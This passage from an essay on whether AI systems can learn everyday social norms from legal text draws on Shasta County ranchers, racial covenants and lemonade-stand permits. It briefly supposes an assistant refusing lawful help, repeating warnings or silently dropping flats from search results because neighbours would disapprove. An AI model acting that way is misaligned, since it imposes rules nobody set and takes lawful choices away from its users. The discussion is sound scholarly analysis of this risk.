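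*Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), which Bicchieri co-wrote, tests what models have learned about enforcement by examining whether they anticipate who will respond to a breach and how. This was much of what a newcomer to Shasta County needed to learn. She could have known that owners were responsible for their cattle without knowing that she should start with a telephone call, or that gossip came before threats.

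Norms this local are the hardest to learn from text. Models still confuse the norms of whole countries, which have newspapers, novels and travel guides, and far less is written about a county or a trade. A general model would probably answer a question about stray cattle by describing the manners that Americans expect of neighbours anywhere. It might well recommend an apology, which would happen to be right for Shasta County. It would be less likely to mention that ranchers there kept a mental account of favours, or that a cattleman who paid damages could expect a rebuke from other cattlemen. To check a model's answers about a community that nobody has written about, a researcher has to go there and ask.

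### Where legal text shows through

General models learn from both law and ordinary writing, so asking them what is reasonable can give some idea of which has more influence when the two disagree. Arbel repeated three experiments on lay judgement with models in place of people. Each model answered in separate sessions so that it could not adjust one answer to fit another. The model played a person of a stated age, education and political leaning in one version of each experiment, and answered as an ordinary AI assistant in the other.

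The first experiment was one of Jaeger's on negligence. Participants judged someone who had failed to take a precaution. Either 90 or 10 per cent of people took this precaution, and it was either worth its cost or too expensive. The table shows how much each factor added to the negligence rating on a 21-point scale.

| | Precaution is common | Precaution is worth its cost | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
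| People | 5.0 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Models playing a person | 9.7 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Models as assistants | 8.5 | 6.8 | 1.3 |

Like people, the models gave more weight to what others do than to cost, although legal textbooks emphasise cost. But cost mattered much more to the models than to people, for whom its effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Arbel suggests that models may have learned from legal sources that cost ought to matter. Alternatively, Jaeger's sample may have been too small to detect a real effect in people. The first explanation fits the results somewhat better, because the effect of cost was about a third smaller when models played an ordinary person, although they still did not come close to the human pattern.

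In the second experiment, a shop assistant lied to a customer who was buying something only to earn reward points. People thought a lie about the points mattered more to the customer than a lie about what the product was, yet they also thought he had consented more fully when the lie was about the points. Legal doctrine would suggest the opposite, because a lie that matters more should undermine consent more. Seven of the eight models reproduced each half of this pattern, although they saw much less consent overall than people did. The third experiment concerned a fee hidden in small print. Answering as ordinary people, five of the eight models were closer to lay respondents and three were closer to legally trained ones, but with so few models the split could be due to chance.

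Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. On several points where legal doctrine and lay opinion conflict, the models' answers agreed with lay opinion, which is evidence that legal text does not overwhelm everything else in a general model.

Some of the answers that Patel and colleagues collected look more like recalled law. Asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs, nearly all the models answered 24, which California's statute treats as reasonable. People's answers varied far more and tended to be higher. Asked how long the government may detain an immigrant to remove them from the country, the median person answered 10 days and the median model 90. Federal law generally allows 90 days to carry out a removal order. Patel and colleagues interpret this second result as a leaning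 towards the government, but the models may have taken the figure from the statute. That would be a sensible way to answer a question about what is "legally reasonable", but a poor guide to what people think. Recall cannot explain every difference, however. The median model wanted a car maker to spend 5 per cent of its profits on extra safety features, compared with 15 per cent among people, and no well-known statute sets either figure.

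None of these studies varied the amount of legal text in a model's training, so they cannot measure its effect directly. Together, they suggest that general models learned most of what they know about everyday manners from other writing, and that law mainly influences their answers when a question sounds legal and the law supplies a definite number or test. Training more heavily on legal text would probably strengthen that influence, but it would be unlikely to improve the models' weak knowledge of how norms differ between societies or counties, because legal text rarely records those differences either.

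## Whether the gap defeats the case for learning values from law

Someone who thought that the gap between law and social norms ruined the proposal to learn values from law could argue as follows:

1. Researchers offer law as the source from which AI systems should learn a society's values.
2. Legal text omits many norms of ordinary conduct and contradicts others.
3. A system can learn only what its sources contain.
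4. A system needs those norms to act well among people.
5. Legal text is therefore not enough.

The conclusion follows from statements 2 to 4 alone. Statement 1 matters because it determines whose position the conclusion threatens, and researchers who want AI systems to use law want quite different things from it.

### What researchers want from law

Most of Nay's arguments concern law's legitimacy, which does not depend on informal norms such as ranchers apologising for stray cattle. His description of public law as a knowledge base of democratically endorsed values can still be true if it covers only the values that a democracy has formally adopted. No legislature enacted the norm against billing a neighbour, so its absence from the knowledge base is not a mistake.

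In an online version of the argument, however, Nay went further and suggested that legal reasoning, legal standards and public law could give a very capable system a picture of human wants full enough to limit the solutions it would consider. This may be right about disasters. Law and social norms both forbid poisoning a reservoir to win a dispute over water, and a system could learn that from the criminal code. But when a neighbour telephones about a stray cow, the owner can lawfully apologise or deny liability, and the code gives no reason to prefer the apology.

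Kolt and colleagues already accept that law is an incomplete source of values. They call legal alignment a "lower bound", necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient, and say that law encodes "only a small subset of a community's values". The absence of queueing rules from legal text is another example of this incompleteness, so it doesn't count against their position.

Their claim that legality is necessary is easier to challenge. If legality is a lower bound on goodness, every good action must be lawful. Yet they acknowledge that civil disobedience, which breaks the law, can be morally desirable. They also mention the defence of necessity, but this is a weaker exception, because a driver who speeds to a hospital and has a legal defence may not have acted unlawfully. The lower bound is therefore a sound general rule with exceptions. In Shasta County it would rule out shooting a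 neighbour's cattle, which many people thought was justified after a warning, but it would not require anyone to apologise.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors treat law as an authority to obey. They argue that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for people) should rigorously obey a broad set of laws in high-stakes settings such as government, and refuse illegal orders. For example, a police department's agent should refuse to tap a journalist's phone without a warrant, even if everyone in the department considers such taps normal. The gap between law and social norms is no objection to this proposal, which is meant to make law prevail over such customs.

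An earlier procedure of O'Keefe's, as reported in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026), shows where a system would still need social norms. Under this procedure, the system never takes a clearly illegal action. If an action might be illegal, it consults an adviser and weighs the expected legal consequences against the benefit to the person it serves. Otherwise it goes ahead.

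Suppose the stray cow costs $15 to fetch and has eaten $50 worth of grass, and her owner's system cannot tell whether she is in open or closed range. If only one victim in a hundred makes a claim, the expected legal cost of leaving her there is at most 50 cents, so the system leaves her. Estimating more accurately how seldom ranchers sue gives the system less reason to fetch her, unless it also counts the neighbours' goodwill as a benefit to the owner, and it could not learn the value of that goodwill from the statutes.

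### Boeglin's law-first approach

Boeglin, an American legal scholar who also worked on the survey by Kolt and colleagues, gives law a larger role than O'Keefe does. He thinks earlier writers treated law as an umpire that penalises badly aligned systems. He wants developers to use it as a coach as well, because lawyers have spent centuries working out how one person should act for another. His example is a user who asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500 motor race, when a room may cost $1,000. He divides alignment into four problems and finds legal guidance on each:

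- Control means keeping the system to its task. Under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, an agent needs authority, so the system should not book a room without it.
- Orientation means deciding whose interests the system serves. An agent owes loyalty to the person it acts for, so the system should not pick a worse hotel because it pays the developer a higher commission.
- Divination means working out what the user wants. Contract law interprets words in context, which would help the system decide whether a cheaper room in nearby Indianapolis would do.
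- Ethics covers what the system must not do for the user, such as blackmailing the hotelier to get a discount.

Much of this would be good advice even if nobody lived by the law. A duty of loyalty suits an assistant whatever people in Speedway expect of one another. The gap matters more for divination, because there Boeglin relies on the open standard of reasonableness. He considers a robot that has to move boxes through an office with a vase in the middle and has no instructions about the vase. He argues that the robot must avoid breaking the vase because that is the reasonable thing to do. He describes reasonableness as a funnel that brings parts of social and commercial custom into law. But the robot still has to learn from somewhere that people care about a vase on a desk and probably don't care about a cracked one in a skip.

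The gap also matters when the law permits several courses of action. Boeglin suggests that an AI system could choose among them by looking for deeper principles in the law, turning to another ethical theory, or leaving the choice to a human, usually the person it serves. He thinks the incompleteness of law would be a serious problem if AI systems acted independently. But he expects almost all of them to act as somebody's agent, and for an agent he considers law "a robust guide to ethical action".

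Leaving the choice to the user works for her own preferences, but less well for social norms, which depend on what other people expect. Suppose a newcomer to Shasta County asks her assistant what to do after her goat eats a neighbour's tomatoes. If the assistant asks what she would prefer, she may say she would like to send $20. She doesn't know that her neighbour would find this cold and would rather have help replanting, so the assistant can't learn this from her.

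Frank Ellis's case is different because he knew what his neighbours expected and ignored it. A loyal agent that left every lawful choice to him would have helped him run loose cattle across open range.

Boeglin suggests that developers could supplement law with industry standards, polls and other evidence of what people ordinarily want. He also accepts that they may adopt ethical commitments that go beyond the law, such as a ban on generating legal hate speech. These additions could help both the newcomer and Ellis's neighbours, but a system would have to rely on them more than his description of law as a robust guide suggests.

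### Whether the missing norms matter

The field studies leave little doubt that legal text lacks many everyday norms, even though open standards bring some of them in. A defender of law could reply that the missing norms are trivial, since legislatures deal with murder, fraud and pollution and leave matters like tomatoes and cinema queues to good manners. If so, a system that learned from law might get everything important right and err only in small matters of courtesy.

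But some of the missing norms, such as those about cancelled orders and dismissing workers, are not trivial. An ordinary assistant's work also consists mostly of small matters. An assistant that drafts a thousand emails will rarely come close to breaking the law, and its user will mostly judge it on whether the emails offend anyone.

The reply is more convincing if the aim is to stop a very capable system from causing a catastrophe. Legal text clearly prohibits killing people and sabotaging power stations, and a system that didn't know how ranchers settle a debt would not be much more dangerous.

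### Norms from one source and authority from another

A system can generally learn only what its sources contain, so the gap between law and informal norms counts against learning values from law only if law is the only source. Developers don't need to limit themselves to law. General models already predict many norms that they probably didn't learn from statutes. A developer could use conversations, fiction and surveys to teach a system what people expect of one another, and use law to decide what the system must not do.

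Readers raised a similar possibility when Nay posted his argument on forums for people interested in AI risk. He had written that law was the only legitimate source of societal values for a very advanced system. One commenter replied that law expresses values only partially and that such a system could also draw on fiction and direct observation. The commenter thought that democracies tend to use law to set constraints, and that people and communities pursue their values within those constraints. The commenter also denied that a law is legitimate merely because a government has imposed it.

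The point about open spaces was part of a complaint that legal theory is too imprecise to be useful. Nay answered the point by describing what lawyers know about writing instructions. A rule such as "do not drive more than 60 miles per hour" is clear, but a driver who follows it may get a dying passenger to hospital too late. A standard such as "drive reasonably" can adapt to cases that nobody foresaw. Nay also agreed that his argument depends on democratic government making a law legitimate.

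The distinction between rules and standards would help anyone who gives instructions to an AI system. It doesn't resolve the point about open spaces, because someone can know how to word an instruction without knowing how people behave when there isn't one. Even "drive reasonably" is little use to a system that doesn't know how reasonable people drive.

Another commenter pointed out that lying and making a child cry are usually legal, though an AI system should understand that people object to both. Nay agreed that ethics outside the law had a role, but only in aligning a system with the particular person it serves. He would rely on law to align it with society as a whole.

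Social norms fit neither side of this division. The Shasta norm that an owner fetches his cow and apologises isn't just a rancher's own preference, because his neighbours expect him to do it whatever he prefers. It also isn't a decision by society as a whole, because no legislature or court made it. Nay is right that nobody has authority to impose one ethical theory on everyone, but a system can find out what a particular group expects without choosing an ethical theory.

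Law does have an advantage as something to learn. Boeglin argues that it offers a huge number of authoritative examples, and that lawyers agree about whether an action is legal much more than people agree about whether it is ethical. He points out that appeal courts uphold more than 90 per cent of federal trial court decisions. This is only indirect evidence of agreement, because appeal judges defer to trial judges on many questions and so uphold some decisions they would not have made themselves. Social norms can have checkable answers too. Lane and colleagues paid people to match the most common rating, and a developer could test a system against ratings collected this way. But researchers would have to repeat the survey in each community, whereas a statute covers a whole state.

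If a system gets its norms and its authority from separate sources, it needs a way to combine them. A simple policy would be to never break the law and, among lawful actions, to prefer those that people accept. The table shows how law and social norms can agree or conflict.

| | People accept it | People disapprove of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Fetching a stray cow and apologising | Leaving the cow on a neighbour's grass in open range |
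| Unlawful | Running a child's lemonade stand without a required permit | Stealing the neighbour's cattle |

The policy works well for the three examples about cattle, but other actions fall into the same categories. A mixed-race couple who move into a hostile street, like the owner who leaves his cow, are doing something lawful that people around them disapprove of. A white homeowner who refused to sell to a Black family in 1970 because his neighbours expected him to refuse was, like the child selling lemonade, doing something unlawful that people around him accepted. A system with information only about what the law allowed and what people accepted could not distinguish the couple from the cow's owner, or the homeowner from the child.

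### Norms that a system should not follow

In the first half of the twentieth century, many American property owners signed racially restrictive covenants, agreements not to sell or rent their homes to Black people or other minorities. In 1945 the Shelleys, a Black family, bought a house in St Louis that was subject to a covenant from 1911, and neighbours sued to keep them out. The Supreme Court ruled in *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948) that courts could not enforce such covenants, but it did not forbid owners from signing them or following them voluntarily.

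The legal scholars Richard Brooks and Carol Rose argue in *Saving the Neighborhood* (2013) that covenants kept some of their force after this decision because they worked as signals. Buyers, estate agents and lenders could tell from a clause in the deeds that the white owners in an area expected one another to keep it white. Brooks and Rose think these signals mattered most where neighbours did not know one another well enough to maintain the norm by personal pressure alone.

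An unenforceable clause can change what people do. Suppose an estate agent in 1950 would earn $600 from selling a house to a Black family, but would lose $2,000 of later business if the neighbours objected. He expects to gain from the sale only if he thinks the chance of an objection is below 30 per cent. If seeing a covenant in the deeds raises his estimate from 20 to 50 per cent, he turns the family away, even though he knows no court would enforce the covenant.

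Covenants count against the claim that acting well requires following a community's norms. An AI system that had helped the estate agent meet the neighbours' expectations would have helped to exclude the family. But the system would still have had reason to know about the norm. A Black family choosing a house in 1950 had good reason to find out which streets were hostile, and an adviser who knew only that courts no longer enforced covenants would have given them a dangerously incomplete answer. Statement 4 is therefore more defensible as the claim that a system needs to know people's norms to act well among them, including some norms that it should refuse to follow. The conclusion still follows, because legal text often doesn't provide that knowledge.

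Covenants are also unusual in that legal text recorded the norm. Many of the clauses are still in county land records, and a model trained on deeds could learn what white owners expected. To learn that it should not act on those expectations, it would need other law, especially the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which banned racial discrimination in most housing sales and rentals.

Here law as an authority corrects both an informal norm and an older legal document. But before 1948, a system that obeyed the courts would have helped to enforce covenants. Kolt and colleagues hold that a robustly aligned system should not comply with laws that support racial discrimination, and they mention international human rights as one possible standard. If they are right, a system needs a standard for judging both laws and norms, and it cannot get one simply by learning more of either.

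### Deliberate silence

Lawmakers sometimes leave a matter unregulated because they think the state should not interfere, even if most people have strong views about it. In 1957 the Wolfenden Committee, appointed by the British government, recommended decriminalizing private homosexual acts between consenting men. The judge Patrick Devlin objected that a society may use law to protect its shared morality. In *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963), Hart replied that widespread disapproval does not by itself justify punishment. He distinguished positive morality, which a group accepts, from critical morality, the principles used to judge positive morality. Parliament changed the law for England and Wales in 1967, when many people still disapproved of homosexuality.

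In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a government could be wrong to ban ways of life even if it regarded them as worthless, because coercion takes away people's control over their own lives.

A developer who filled every silence in the law with local norms could therefore undo a deliberate choice. Suppose an assistant in 1968 had refused to help two men rent a flat together because their neighbours would object. The law no longer treated their private life as a crime, but the assistant would have penalised them for it anyway. If most letting agents in the country had used the assistant, it would also have had more power than a disapproving neighbour.

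This is a strong argument against making AI systems enforce norms on their users, but not against teaching them the norms. Hart and Raz were mainly concerned with coercion, and telling the two men that a particular landlord was hostile would not have coerced them. The distinction is less clear when an assistant keeps repeating a warning, or silently leaves flats out of its search results because the neighbours would disapprove. The user may then lose a choice even though the assistant never refused a request.

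The argument also does not apply equally to all norms. When the owner of a stray cow ignores his neighbour's telephone call, the neighbour is harmed. This gives a system acting for the owner a reason to consider the norm against ignoring such calls. That reason is absent when neighbours merely dislike how someone lives. Hart's opponents would reply that people disagree about what counts as harm to others. For example, property owners who signed racial covenants often claimed to be protecting the value of their homes.

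### Who may choose among informal norms

If a system should follow only some norms, somebody has to decide which. Kolt and colleagues criticise the present arrangement, in which companies write most of the specifications for their own systems with little public scrutiny. Boeglin would let the system defer to its developer, the company that deploys it or the user, but none of these represents the neighbours. A local majority could represent more of them, but a majority of white owners may have supported the covenants. Boeglin sees a benefit in adapting systems to local culture but worries about places where that culture includes discrimination by race, religion or sex.

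Nay could accept that legal text is a poor record of social norms and still question, on grounds of legitimacy, anyone's right to choose among those norms without a vote or a court. Learning norms from novels and surveys gives someone better information about ordinary conduct than statutes do, but no additional authority to decide which norms a system should act on.

Law can supply some of that authority by ruling out certain norms, even where it doesn't address the rest. In 1971 a federal appeals court considered the case of Celio Diaz, whom Pan American World Airways had refused to hire as a flight attendant because he was a man. The court accepted the airline's evidence that passengers preferred women, but ruled that this preference could not justify the policy. An AI system that screened job applicants could apply the same principle, using surveys to learn what customers expect and anti-discrimination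 law to decide which expectations to disregard.

This method leaves most choices open. No statute settles whether an assistant in Shasta County should follow the ranchers' norm against asking for money or a newcomer's view that people should pay for what their animals eat. The assistant could explain both views to its user, but if it negotiates with the neighbour on her behalf, it has to act on one of them.

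### When a harmless custom breaks the law

In 2015, police in Overton, Texas, closed a lemonade stand that two young sisters were running without a permit. In 2019, the state legislature stopped towns from requiring permits for such stands. Before then, a parent in Overton might have asked an AI assistant to design a sign and order the lemons. Most human helpers would have done both without thinking about the law.

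Boeglin would probably let the assistant help with the lemonade sale. He notes that the United States has hundreds of thousands of laws and regulatory provisions, and that no person can obey them all perfectly. He suggests that a system could be "rule-guided" without being "rule-governed", a distinction he borrows from the legal scholar Henry Prakken. Such a system would focus on serious risks of breaking laws that carry meaningful penalties and that officials regularly enforce. O'Keefe and his co-authors ask for rigorous obedience mainly in high-stakes settings, so their proposal need not prevent this help either. Kolt and colleagues recognise that the law can excuse minor infractions, and think that AI systems that never resisted the law would create problems of their own. But they also warn that letting systems choose which laws to follow could undermine the principle that law applies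 equally to everyone.

Regular enforcement is a poor test of whether a law matters. For its first twenty years, the Fair Housing Act gave the federal housing department little power beyond investigating complaints and trying to settle them. A system that disregarded weakly enforced laws in the 1970s might have disregarded this one, which protected people from serious harm. To treat the lemonade stand differently from housing discrimination, the system would have to judge how much harm each violation does. People who benefit from a custom can misjudge how much it harms others.

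The decision is also harder for a system that many people use. A neighbour who helps with one unlicensed stand affects one street, while a widely used assistant makes the same choice in many towns. If it refused to help without a permit, it would in effect make the rule stricter, like a car that never exceeds the speed limit. If it helped and never mentioned permits, the rule could stop having any effect even though nobody had repealed it.

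An assistant that only gives advice can avoid some of this difficulty by telling the parent about the permit and leaving the decision to her. A self-driving car can't leave the decision to a person at every stop sign, so its developer has to decide in advance, as Tesla did with rolling stops.
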